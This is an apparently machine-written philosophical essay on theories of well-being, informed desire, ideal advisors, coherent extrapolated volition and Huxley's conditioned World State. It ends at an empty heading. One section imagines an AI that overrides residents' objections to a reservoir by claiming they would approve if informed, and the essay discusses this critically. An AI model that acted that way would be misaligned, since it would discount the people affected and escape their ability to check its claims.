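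If the treatment left Ruth able to question what she loves, her life seems to lack little. The planner may still have wronged her by making such a large decision about her mind. Her approval also doesn't show that he chose the right goods, since a planner who admired Genghis Khan could have raised people to be just as content as mounted warriors.

### Goods that leave a person cold

The planner might have supplied the goods without making anyone love them. Heathwood describes Ira, a happy autistic man who kept up friendships through his twenties because people told him he should. He got no pleasure from them and nothing else he wanted, and when he let them lapse he wondered why he hadn't done so sooner. Doualy, a student, takes a course in medieval Japanese history because knowledge is on a philosopher's list of goods. She learns the material, but it never interests her or proves useful.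 Heathwood thinks neither benefited.

Heathwood derives the "resonance constraint" from such cases. Under this constraint, a thing is basically good for someone only if she has a favourable attitude towards it, or if it involves her having a favourable attitude towards something. The object of that attitude must also be real, or she must believe that it is. Being pleased with a newly finished floor automatically meets the constraint, because being pleased is itself such an attitude. Friendship and knowledge do not automatically meet it, and Heathwood takes this as a reason to reject objective lists.

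A list theorist could reply, as Heathwood notes, that Ira never had real friends, because friendship requires some warmth on both sides. This reply doesn't help with Doualy, who certainly acquired knowledge. But one history course is a small good at best, and readers may be mistaking a slight benefit for none.

Even if the constraint is correct, it does not follow that a favourable attitude is enough. According to hybrid theories, well-being requires both a worthwhile object and a favourable attitude towards it. Derek Parfit sketched a theory on which it is good for people to have knowledge, mutual love and awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. Robert Adams holds that well-being consists primarily in enjoying what is excellent. Heathwood suggests that the natural way to measure this is to multiply the amount of enjoyment by the excellence of its object. With invented scores out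 of 10, the results are:

| Activity | Enjoyment | Excellence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta sorts parcels | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Doualy studies Japanese history | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Ruth designs sea walls | 9 | 7 | 63 |

On this formula, a planner who made Doualy love her course as much as Ruth loves her work would raise the course's value from 0 to 63. Raising Marta's enjoyment to 10 would add only one point. A hybrid theory can therefore strongly favour engineering people's enthusiasms, provided the planner chooses excellent things for them to love.

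Heathwood objects that such theories undervalue ordinary fun. An aunt who wants to give her niece the best possible birthday can take her to hear Tokyo Jetz, whom the girl would adore, or the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, whom she would like well enough. If her enjoyment would be 9 for Tokyo Jetz and 6 for Ma, and the excellence of their music is 4 and 8, the formula multiplies enjoyment by excellence and favours Ma by 48 to 36. Heathwood thinks Tokyo Jetz would give her the better night. He concludes that one thing benefits a person more than another only if it also resonates more with her. The formula also gives no value to enjoying a beer if no taste is objectively excellent.

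A theory could instead count every enjoyment in full unless its object is positively bad. This solves the problem of the beer, but it makes Marta's enjoyment of sorting parcels worth as much as Ruth's enjoyment of her work. Heathwood's stronger principle has the same result, since both women are equally enthusiastic. He would say that Ruth's life is better in some other way, perhaps because it is more meaningful. It seems more plausible that it is also better for Ruth. A theory could allow this by giving harmless pleasures some value and excellent ones more, though it might still imply that the niece should go to hear Ma.

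*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains that hybrid theories appeal to philosophers because they exclude defective desires without alienating people from their own good. Its objection concerns people who lack any desire for something good. Suppose a severely depressed man's friends visit him every day, but he feels nothing and wants nothing. A hybrid theorist has to say that the visits are good for him only if they lead to something else, such as his recovery. That may be right, but it makes Marta's school look worse, because by removing her interest in friendship, the school also ensured that friends would do her little good if she had them.

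### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin applied a similar requirement to whole lives. According to Clayton's *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (2002), Dworkin thinks living well means responding in the right way to the right challenge. A person's projects and relationships can make her life better only if she identifies with them, which philosophers call the endorsement constraint. Endorsement is necessary but not sufficient, so Marta's approval of her life does not show that it is good.

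Endorsement can also come later. Dworkin gives the example of a child whose parents force him to take piano lessons, and who comes to accept that the lessons made his life better. If later endorsement were always enough, a planner could justify doing anything to people by making them grateful afterwards. Dworkin therefore requires endorsement to be genuine, which excludes endorsement produced by hypnosis or brainwashing. As Clayton puts it, people must come to identify with a different way of life by reflecting on the merits of the alternatives.

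This brings back the question of autonomy, even for people whose friends and work are real. Like everyone else, Ruth came to love friendship without reflecting on the alternatives. *Liberalism and Paternalism (2009)* criticises Dworkin for overlooking how often people hold unreflective convictions and that the law unavoidably helps to shape them. It also calls his limits on later endorsement arbitrary. They would be less arbitrary if he required only that people remain able to revise their values. Ruth would then meet this requirement unless the planner had made her unable to doubt him.

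If Ruth does not pass, Dworkin would have to say that thirty years of friendship with Ben did her no good, because he makes endorsement necessary. That is hard to believe. His better complaint is that the planner took over what he calls "the most important part of the challenge" of leading a life, which is working out what is valuable in it. Ruth can lose that and still benefit from her friendship.

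A government can encourage worthwhile activities without taking over this task. Clayton argues that subsidising them is compatible with Dworkin's requirements because it removes no options and forces nobody to take part, provided the subsidies are not so large that they inhibit people's deliberation. He adds that if smaller subsidies took away people's choices, so would private donors who helped others to pursue activities they valued.

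The city could therefore offer Marta cheap evening classes and see whether she takes to them. If she quit after one term and went back to her old routine, Griffin and Kraut could still say she was missing something, and Haybron could say her life suited her. But one term may be too short a test for someone whose school spent years teaching her not to be curious.

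## Informed desire as a substitute for actual desire

Marta doesn't want close friends or evening classes, but she has never had either, so she may not know what she is turning down. Many philosophers think that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they were well informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the marriage would not benefit her because, unknown to her, they are incompatible. A man has no desire for pineapple, but it would benefit him because he would love it if he tasted it.

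Sumner's information condition deals only with cases like the first. It discounts satisfaction that people already have, and the man who has never tasted pineapple has no satisfaction from it to discount. An informed-desire theorist replaces his actual attitude with the one he would have if he were informed, and so can count pineapple as good for him even while he is indifferent to it. If Marta would revise her 9 on learning what friendship is like, Sumner can say that her satisfaction is worth less than it seems, and the informed-desire theorist can add that friends would be good for her.

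In its simplest form, the theory is:

x is good for S if and only if S would want x for its own sake given full, vivid information.

The information has to be vivid because someone can read a complete chemical analysis of pineapple and still not know how it tastes. The theory also holds that the informed desire is the reason pineapple is good for the man, not just a sign that it is. Most versions count only some informed desires, so that a well-informed person can still sacrifice her own good for someone else's.

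### From Mill's judges to Griffin

John Stuart Mill proposed to settle which of two pleasures is higher by asking people who are fully acquainted with both. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two interpretations of this test. On the "democratic" interpretation, the informed majority's preference makes a pleasure higher. On the "elite" interpretation, experience and education enable the majority to recognise a pleasure that is higher regardless of their preference.

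Henry Sidgwick suggested that the desirable is what someone would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calling it "cognitive psychotherapy", although it is not a form of treatment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a person tests a desire by repeatedly picturing the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process or result from it, and irrational if it would not survive. Suppose a woman cannot enjoy a free afternoon because her parents used to punish her for playing. Whenever the uneasiness returns, she reminds herself that nobody will punish her now. Her aversion to leisure is irrational if enough reminders would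 make it fade. Brandt proposed that philosophers could replace the word "good" with "rationally desired" and lose nothing important.

Brandt's procedure allows only facts and logic to change a person's desires. He excluded the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. The city's campaign to lower expectations breaks these rules when it tells tenants what "sensible" people ask for.

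But some desires survive any amount of reflection because people learned them so firmly as children. Brandt accepted that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that a man who eats compulsively, knowing the danger, then has a rational desire to eat, as does an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational desires, for those that the procedure doesn't affect. Adding this category improves Brandt's account, especially for judging the city's schools. If they made Marta so indifferent to learning that no information could move her, Brandt has to call her indifference rational. With a third category, he could say that the facts neither support nor undermine it.

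In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a person's own wants and preferences must be the ultimate test of what is good for him. But he distinguished "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on error, from "true" ones. True preferences are those a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thought social policy should serve true preferences, except for antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism or envy.

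His condition about states of mind covers some cases that information does not. Sen and Williams point out in their introduction that a person living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. She may know what freedom is like. If fear is an obstacle to rational choice, her true preferences could still include freedom.

James Griffin's theory in *Well-Being* (1986) is less demanding than Harsanyi's. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, classifies Harsanyi's theory as "ideal" because it requires complete information and flawless reasoning, and Griffin's as "informed". An informed preference is one that a person can form with accurate information and careful judgement about her options. A tenant choosing between two flats would need to know about the rent and the damp in each, but not about every flat in the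 city.

### Asking about the drug

Applying the formula to the drugged city would require telling residents that the waterworks is adding a drug to their water and that their housing and health have not improved. They would also need to know whether the drug makes them enjoy life more or only makes them want more of the water, and whether it fixes their mood at 9 or raises the whole range. They would then need to vividly imagine a year on the drug, including a bad day at work and a funeral, and the same year without it.

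Two residents could learn all this and reach different conclusions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Ines's informed desire for a better mood would have strength 8 and her desire for feelings that respond to events would have strength 3, while Omar's would have strengths 4 and 7. A drug that fixes everyone's mood at 9 fulfils the first desire and frustrates the second, so it leaves Ines 5 points better off and Omar 3 points worse off. If the drug instead raises the whole range of moods, their feelings still respond to events, so Ines gains 8 points and Omar gains 4. The theory gives no reason to prefer his priorities to hers.

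Both might also want, for its own sake, not to have their minds altered in secret. If this counts as a desire about their own lives, the secrecy both wrongs them and makes them worse off.

The answer may depend on whether residents form these desires before or after drinking the drugged water. Brandt would presumably say before, since he excluded artificially induced feelings. That prevents the drug from influencing their judgment of it. But a resident who has been in low spirits for years may be unable to imagine what cheerfulness is like, and the surest way for her to find out is to take the drug. A temporary trial, like the one for the man who cares too much about money, is probably the best compromise, although once her low spirits return, she might remember the cheerful months as silly.

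### Enoch's watch

David Enoch argues in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that informed-desire theorists have no good reason to correct people's desires. He compares desires to a watch. People repair a watch because the correct time does not depend on what it shows. If whatever the watch showed were the correct time, nobody would have a reason to repair it. Similarly, correcting desires makes sense if they help people detect what is good for them independently of those desires. But informed-desire theorists are subjectivists, who think that desires make things good, so it is unclear what there is to correct.

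Enoch thinks subjectivists therefore face a dilemma. If they count actual desires, their theory is well motivated but gives the wrong answer about the high-school sweetheart. If they count informed desires, the answers improve, but he thinks this is not enough, since one could devise many theories to fit the same answers. People do often find out more about an option before deciding whether it would be good for them, but Enoch replies that they do so because they assume there is an independent fact to discover. The one way out he allows is for subjectivists to say that this assumption is mistaken and offer a revised concept of value that keeps the habit of checking. Sobel points out that many subjectivists, including Brandt, had been doing this all along.

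Sobel's main reply is that people can be right or wrong about what an option would really be like. Suppose a researcher wants to know which flavour of ice cream a woman likes best. He has her rinse her mouth between samples, makes sure she is equally hungry each time and varies the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. He wants her to taste the flavours as they are, and he doesn't have to assume that one is objectively best or that he knows which she will choose. Sobel argues that a desire based on ignorance is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it. He adds that philosophers who wanted to rig a theory to give the answers they liked would be unlikely to choose a test whose results are so hard to know.

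Enoch was not persuaded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but the ice cream example seems to answer his original challenge. Someone can think a flavour is good for her only because she likes it and still have an excellent reason not to taste it with toothpaste in her mouth.

It is less clear that the reply supports everything informed-desire theorists need. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart already has a desire, and the facts show that it is for an imaginary marriage. The man who has never tasted pineapple has no such desire to correct. Sobel says that pineapple suits him because he would like it as he is now, which is plausible for something he can try in ten seconds. Marta might need a year among friends to learn what friendship is like, and that year might change her. Heathwood's complacency pill also leaves people wanting a life they would have refused. To distinguish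 the year from the pill, a theorist must separate finding out what something is like from acquiring a taste for it, and the ice cream test is too quick to show how.

Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. In the drugged city, idealization would have to correct residents' beliefs about their water and also select the mood in which they should judge it. Sobel's reply justifies correcting the beliefs much better than it justifies selecting the mood. Enoch's suspicion remains reasonable when a critic keeps adding conditions until the residents want friends and interesting work, because she is then choosing the conditions to fit a view she already holds about what is good for them.

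Some desire theorists avoid the dispute by appealing only to actual desires. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, holds that desire theorists have no principled basis for moving to informed desires, and that a desire should not count for less merely because a false belief caused it. Heathwood also defends the actual-desire view. Its defenders can say that the marriage fulfils one of the woman's desires but would frustrate many others over the years, and that the man would want the taste of pineapple while he was eating it. The view then gives the right verdict in both of Sobel's examples without appealing to hypothetical desires. It still faces the familiar objection that it counts implanted desires too.

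### Finding out what people would want

A government that wanted to use the informed-desire theory would have to discover preferences that many people do not yet have. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that this is possible. He and his colleagues see no general reason to think that every confused person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and he calls the hope of reconstructing such preferences "a mirage".

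Fumagalli replies that the theory requires only that preferences be accurately informed and reasonably consistent, however people came to have them, and not that people have an inner rational agent. One consistency condition is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People sometimes violate it, but experiments suggest that many are willing to revise their choices when they notice. Researchers can also ask factual questions to check whether people understand their options, and track their eye movements to see whether they have looked at every option.

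Fumagalli's main example is a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They treat one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with irrelevant features of the situation, they leave the matter open, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about the options. The result can be a range. A hypothetical tenant might pay an extra 40 a month for a dry flat when the question mentions lung disease, and 25 when it doesn't. If she made no mistake either time, her informed preference lies somewhere between the two.

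The strength of an informed desire is hard to measure too. Harsanyi inferred strength from the risks people take. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, the prize must matter to him about a thousand times as much as the $5, although it is only 200 times as large. That inference assumes he knows the odds. If he thought his chance was one in a hundred, the same purchase would show only that the prize mattered about a hundred times as much. A researcher who wants his true preferences has to guess what he would have paid had he known the real odds.

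Fumagalli concedes that such reconstructions usually depend on assumptions about what welfare is, and that they may fail when people's choices are inconsistent throughout. But he thinks critics exaggerate how often this happens. He also defends the stronger claim that welfare consists in fulfilling informed preferences, against Hausman and McPherson's view that preferences are only evidence of welfare. He argues partly that people tend to do better when they act on informed and consistent preferences, for example because they achieve more of their own goals. That is a good reason to consult such preferences, but Hausman and McPherson can accept it too, since it doesn't show that the preferences make anything good.

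His defence is convincing for a consumer who misread a label or a saver who miscalculated. It would also work for residents who believed the false news, once they had heard the truth. The drugged residents are harder to assess. If the tenant would pay 40 for a dry flat when sober and 5 after a glass of the drugged water, and understands the flat equally well both times, Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves a very wide range, from 5 to 40, for the flat's value to the tenant.

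Conditioned residents would not cause this problem, since they would turn down the dry flat every time. The method would therefore give its most definite results for the people whose preferences the city had engineered most thoroughly.

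## Ideal advisors and extrapolated approval

Information can change what a person needs as well as what she wants. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would already know the time, so she wouldn't want to look it up. If the person's good depended on what that version wanted for herself, looking up the time would do her no good.

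Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this result by treating the informed person as an advisor. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines giving her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of her mind, body, history and circumstances, and a flawless ability to choose means to her ends. He calls the result A+. In slightly simplified form, his definition is:

X is good for A if and only if A+, if she were in A's actual condition and circumstances, would want A to want X.

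The informed filmgoer would want her uninformed self to look up the time. Similarly, A+ has nothing left to learn, so she wants no more knowledge for herself, but she may well want A to want it.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of him who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. But clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, including his dehydration, his present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them.

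Railton also expects people to learn from how they feel. Tad, a traveller with the same illness as Lonnie, happens to want clear liquids and soon perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Over time, such experiences tend to bring people's wants closer to what is good for them. Residents of the city with the drugged water can't learn this way, because they feel good whether or not what they want is good for them. They would therefore depend more on the advisor, whom nobody can consult.

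### What an advisor would have to know

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. Fifteen years later he defended idealization against Enoch. The two positions are compatible because there can be a good reason to correct people's desires even if nobody could correct them completely.

One of his objections is that a person has too many advisors. Suppose a sailor's informed self at 25 would tell him to stay at sea, and his informed self at 60 would tell him to go home and raise his children. Picking one age seems arbitrary, and combining the two verdicts requires a way to weigh them. Railton can partly answer this because he dates each interest to the time when the facts behind it exist, so the younger advisor speaks for the sailor at 25. But the sailor is choosing how to spend the next 35 years, and Railton leaves open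 how to handle interests that change over time.

Sobel also thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. After thirty years of running a nightclub, a woman could not experience a convent the way a nun who has known little else does. The advisor would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and finally recover all her memories. Sobel objects that the advisor would then remember the convent from an outlook that also includes the nightclub, so she may misjudge what the nun's life was worth to the nun. He adds that the process might drive her mad. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that requiring her to be sane may not help, since anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for that person might go mad too.

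These problems are much less serious for a theory that requires less information. A woman choosing between two jobs does not need to have lived every life open to her, and a rough comparison may be enough. But such a theory does not give an exact answer in every case, and its defenders have to say how much information is enough.

Finally, an advisor used to a magnificent life might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Sobel compares her to someone who imagines his life after severe brain damage and judges it by what he would lose. Railton's definition gives some protection, because A+ has to imagine being in A's place. But Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set her own desires aside when she does. He regards this as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences can change them. That seems right, but it means that even a perfectly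 informed advisor could give bad advice.

### An advisor who is no longer the same person

Connie Rosati (1995) asks why anyone should care what such an advisor wants. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains her argument using the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this hurts them, her advisor must be able to empathise with them. If the woman herself lacks empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

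The woman could reply that she wanted an advisor because she suspected she was missing something. Rosati partly accepts this. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Rosati allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided the advisor's standpoint answers the concerns that made the person seek advice. But she also warns that becoming fully informed would change someone so much that it might introduce repugnant traits. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* responds to Rosati's related complaint that the theory identifies people with their current motives and ignores their ideals. Beaulieu counts those ideals among their motives, which helps a woman who is tactless but wishes she were kinder, though not one who is content to be tactless.

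Rosati also argues that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop. Anyone who could appreciate both lives from the inside would have to change so completely between them that she would have no stable personality from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such a person is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments don't affect theories that require only as much information as a person can absorb, and he thinks Rosati might accept such a theory.

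### Advice that a person could accept

Shemmer objects that Railton never says what standards the advisor should use. If she wanted leisure for herself and endless hard work for the actual person, we would suspect malice. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means caring about someone's well-being, which the definition is supposed to explain. Shemmer therefore proposes that the advisor may recommend only what she could justify to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust.

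Advice not to drink a glass of petrol easily passes, because a man who believes it is gin could examine evidence about its contents, and he already wants to stay alive. But he might be in the mood for an action film when his advisor knows that halfway through he will wish he had gone to a drama. Shemmer argues that, because the action film is a good one of its kind, no information could show the man beforehand why he should change his mind. In a more serious case, a man hates gay people, and his informed self has lost that hatred after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay person, so the actual man can only conclude that his advisor has gone mad.

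Most readers think that the drama and freedom from hatred would be good for these men. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either Railton's theory or such intuitions, but it seems possible to keep both. Railton says that facts about a person make things good for him, and one such fact may be that he would be happier without his hatred, whether or not anyone could convince him of it. Shemmer would object that this assumes the answer the advisor was meant to supply. But Railton's definition applies even if nobody delivers the advice, so it is unclear why the advisor should be limited to what her actual self would believe. The limit is much more convincing for a doctor, a government or a machine acting on someone's supposed good, because they have to deal with the actual person.

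### When the conditioning survives

None of these replies removes the difficulty in the case of Marta, the contented parcel sorter. Suppose her school made her indifferent to learning and close friendship, and we now ask what Marta-Plus would want for her.

Full information, like Brandt's procedure, could remove an indifference based on false beliefs but might leave one that came from training. Railton thinks that people's desires generally change with their beliefs, and that people whose beliefs become more alike tend to want more similar things. This is a reason to expect Marta-Plus to be somewhat less placid than Marta. But Railton is describing a tendency among ordinary people, and the school was trying to produce an exception to it.

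Requiring the information to be vivid doesn't solve the problem. Marta-Plus may need the warmth that the school suppressed in order to know friendship from the inside, and without that knowledge she isn't fully informed. But if she has the warmth, Marta can ask, as Rosati does, why the wishes of such a different woman should count. Even a warm Marta-Plus has to say what she would want in Marta's actual condition, and she knows that Marta would be bored at dinner with friends. She might recommend a dull year of dinners if Marta would eventually enjoy them, but only if she thought friendship was worth that year.

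Railton allows that unappealing things may be essential to some people's flourishing because of how those people are made, and he warns against wishful thinking about this. His warning is fair if Marta was born placid, but it is harder to accept if a city made her placid because contented parcel sorters are cheap to provide for.

An obvious remedy is to undo the conditioning before adding the information. But we then have to choose which Marta to inform:

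| Starting point for the advisor | Likely advice | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Marta as she is now | Keep the job and the quiet evenings | The school's influence is part of who she is |
| Marta as a curious child, before school | Find friends and something to study | Her early temperament is more truly hers than what came later |
| Marta as she would be after growing up in another city | Depends on the city | The other upbringing was better, or at least less corrupting |

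Removing everything the school taught her would also remove reading and arithmetic. To remove only the harmful lessons, we have to judge which ones were harmful, and Marta-Plus can't make that judgment for us because her values depend on which lessons are removed. An advisor based on Marta as she is now might be grateful to the school for sparing her a craving for company, while one who had grown up elsewhere might be horrified. Each could endorse the starting point that produced her, so we can't use their endorsements to choose between them.

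The best available test for choosing a starting point is whether an influence leaves people free to consider other ways to live. By that standard, we can keep reading lessons but should exclude training in indifference. The test is reasonable, and it does not require anyone to decide in advance that Marta should have friends. But it means that a theory of manipulation settles most of the question before the advisor is consulted.

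### Coherent extrapolated volition

The artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI design. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful AI should be guided by what people would want under better conditions. He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. In the version given in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments as fast as it could, know themselves perfectly and have more self-control. The AI would act on the results only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. Arbital recommends the proposal only to designers who are extremely confident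 that they can make an AI pursue such a complicated aim.

Yudkowsky explains his reasons in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article. In his example, someone reaches for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. An AI that models her decisions accurately will predict that she drinks it, but it should obviously not help her. If it could separate her basic values from her beliefs, it could replace those beliefs with its own better ones, rerun the model and conclude that she wants water. Yudkowsky compares the task to programming a computer to play chess. Telling it to make "good moves" is useless until somebody defines winning in a form it can compute. He wanted a definition of benefit that programmers could at least approximate without first listing everything people value. He acknowledges that extracting coherent values from the way people actually decide is far from simple.

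The bleach procedure would work well for the residents who hear false news, but it would not help Marta much, because she has few false beliefs to replace. The rest of Yudkowsky's formula might do more for her, because it goes beyond correcting beliefs. If she had grown up further together with people from elsewhere, she might have picked up some of their curiosity. But she doesn't wish she were more curious, so the clause about the people we wish we were would leave her as she is. The formula also requires the extrapolation to proceed as we would wish it to, but Marta's school has shaped those wishes too.

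Requiring agreement makes an AI cautious when people's extrapolated wishes conflict, but people can also agree because they all had the same training. If every city had run schools like Marta's, people's extrapolated wishes might agree closely.

### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that ideal-advisor theories and extrapolated volition have different aims. An ideal-advisor theory is an account of what it is for something to be good for a person, so it must give a plausible answer in every case. Extrapolated volition is meant to help an AI find out what people value, which doesn't require perfect accuracy. Even if a fully informed Marta is impossible, an AI could still learn something useful from a better-informed version of her.

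They then consider a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions sit in a parliament, where they vote and make trades. The sailor's younger and older selves could bargain, which answers Sobel's worry about too many voices. Because each member lives only one life, none of them needs amnesia.

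The model still has problems, several of which Muehlhauser and Williamson point out themselves. No member has experienced all the lives that the parliament must compare. If most possible paths lead to madness, a randomly selected parliament could be made up of mad people. Sufficiently detailed simulations might be beings with moral claims of their own. And members who lead splendid lives might still think the actual person would be better off dead.

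For Marta, the outcome depends on who gets a seat. Suppose a parliament has 100 members, and every Marta who went through the school votes for quiet evenings while every other Marta votes for friends. If the AI starts its simulations at ages 20, 30 and 40, all the members will have gone through the school, and quiet evenings win 100 to 0. If it gives 60 seats to Martas who grew up elsewhere, friends win 60 to 40. The voting procedure is fair in both cases, but the designer determines the result by allocating the seats. Letting the members allocate the seats would not help, since somebody would have to choose the first members.

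The order in which a simulated person learns things may also matter. A Marta who reads a great novel about friendship before spending a month alone may end up with different values from one who spends the month alone first. Railton hopes that one can reach A+ through a series of small changes in belief, but he admits that this works only if their order doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if". Different routes might still lead to many of the same preferences. Hardly any possible Marta would choose a painful illness, for example, and an AI could act on that while leaving her other options open.

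Extrapolation may also leave some questions unanswered. Suppose Marta-Plus has all the facts and is still torn between company and quiet. She can't settle the matter by asking what a fully informed Marta would choose, because she is the fully informed Marta. If the facts leave even her with a decision to make, Marta has less reason to treat Marta-Plus's choice as a discovery about her own good. Marta could take an interest in that choice and still decide differently.

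### Who could check the claim

Suppose an AI advising a city's planners recommends flooding a valley to build a reservoir. Residents object, and the AI replies that they would approve if they knew what it knows. The AI is treating their disapproval as evidence of their ignorance, so no objection can count against its claim unless somebody can test that claim.

According to Shemmer, before trusting a message from her supposed informed self, a person would need to believe that it came from a version of herself, that this version wanted her to have the desire in question, and that it was fully informed and reasoned well. She would also need to believe that it had a justification for its advice and had taken her autonomy into account. If an AI reported what her informed self would say, she would have to trust the AI on all these points.

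When the claim rests on ordinary facts, people can check it by learning them. Suppose the AI predicts that 80 per cent of residents would approve of the reservoir if they read the plans. The city could give the plans to 400 randomly chosen residents, along with material chosen by the project's opponents. If only 52 per cent then approved, sampling error could not explain the gap. The opponents' material matters because an AI that chose all the information could select whatever was most persuasive. Railton's worry about measurement also applies, since weeks of attention from planners might make people friendlier to the project. A second group that received the same attention but no information about the reservoir would help show whether this had happened.

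Some claims about what an informed person would want concern experiences that the person has not had. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign city and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Observers could infer from David's love of music that an informed David would want him to go, but this would not work for someone who has never heard music. They could instead predict that David would become a fan, but it is unclear why that would give him a reason to go now if he is indifferent to music. And if observers must already know that music is good for David to tell what informed David would want, they learn nothing new by asking about informed David.

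Zhuang presents this as a trilemma for Railton's theory. It is a bigger problem for anyone who tries to use the theory than for the theory itself, since Railton can say that there is a fact about David's good even if observers don't know it. An AI that acted on that fact would have to know it, and the people affected would have to trust that it did. David can go to a festival for an hour and leave if he is bored. The residents of the valley can't try out a reservoir that way, although they could visit people who moved away from an earlier one.

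Claims about what people would think after a profound change are the hardest to test. An AI might say that residents would approve of its plans after a thousand years of reflection, or after an improvement to their minds that they can't yet understand. Its record of predictions about reservoirs would be weak evidence for this, because those predictions concerned people much like the present residents. If the AI made the change and the residents then approved, that would not settle the matter either, because Heathwood's complacency pill would also make them approve.

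A trial among conditioned residents would prove little even if the AI's prediction came true, because Marta and her former classmates would judge the city by standards their school had given them.

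## Brave New World and the approval a society produces in itself

If a city conditioned every resident as it conditioned Marta, nobody in it could judge it by any standards but its own. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) imagines a whole planet like this. Ten Controllers govern a World State of two billion people in five castes, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons, who do the simplest work. Almost everyone is content and approves of the system.

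### How the World State makes people content

Technicians grow embryos in bottles and fit each one for its future job. They give the lower castes less oxygen, which stunts the brain first. They pair cold with painful X-rays for embryos who will work in the tropics, so that they grow up hating the cold. Future rocket repairers get half rations when upright and double rations when upside down, and they end up happiest standing on their heads. The Director of the London Hatchery says the secret of happiness is "liking what you've got to do".

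After birth, nurses shape what people like. They let eight-month-old Delta babies crawl towards roses and picture books, then set off sirens and give the babies electric shocks. After about two hundred such lessons, the babies will hate books and flowers for life. The state wants them to hate books because reading might undo their conditioning, and flowers for an economic reason. It had taught an earlier generation of Deltas to love the countryside so that they would pay for transport to it. They did, but they bought nothing else, so the state now teaches Deltas to hate nature and love sports that need expensive equipment.

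Recorded voices teach children slogans in their sleep. Beta children hear how glad they are to be Betas, so they take pride in their caste instead of envying others. Lenina Crowne, a young woman who works at the Hatchery, heard "everybody's happy now" 150 times a night for twelve years. Early experimenters had tried to teach facts this way. A boy called Tommy could recite a sentence beginning "The Nile is the longest river in Africa", but he burst into tears when someone asked him which river was the longest. Lenina may likewise be repeating words she doesn't understand. She insists that she is free and happy, but when her companion Bernard Marx asks whether she would like to be happy in her own way, she says she doesn't know what he means.

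The drug soma relieves any remaining unhappiness, giving people a break from their troubles without a hangover. Workers collect four half-gramme tablets after each shift and six on Saturdays, and the police spray the drug on rioters.

The state has also abolished the family, because parents, spouses and only children give people someone to lose. Lenina's friend is shocked that Lenina has seen only one man for four months. Toddlers spend two mornings a week in a hospital for the dying, where they get the best toys, and chocolate cream when someone dies. This conditions them not to fear death or grieve.

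Serious art and free science might make people want something else, so the Controllers ban old books and restrict scientists to immediate practical problems. They send persistent dissenters to remote islands. Exile makes the society more contented partly by removing discontented people from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 Alphas come to reject the system. A survey would find 95 per cent approval before they left and 100 per cent afterwards, although nobody had changed their mind.

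### Mond's argument and the Savage's reply

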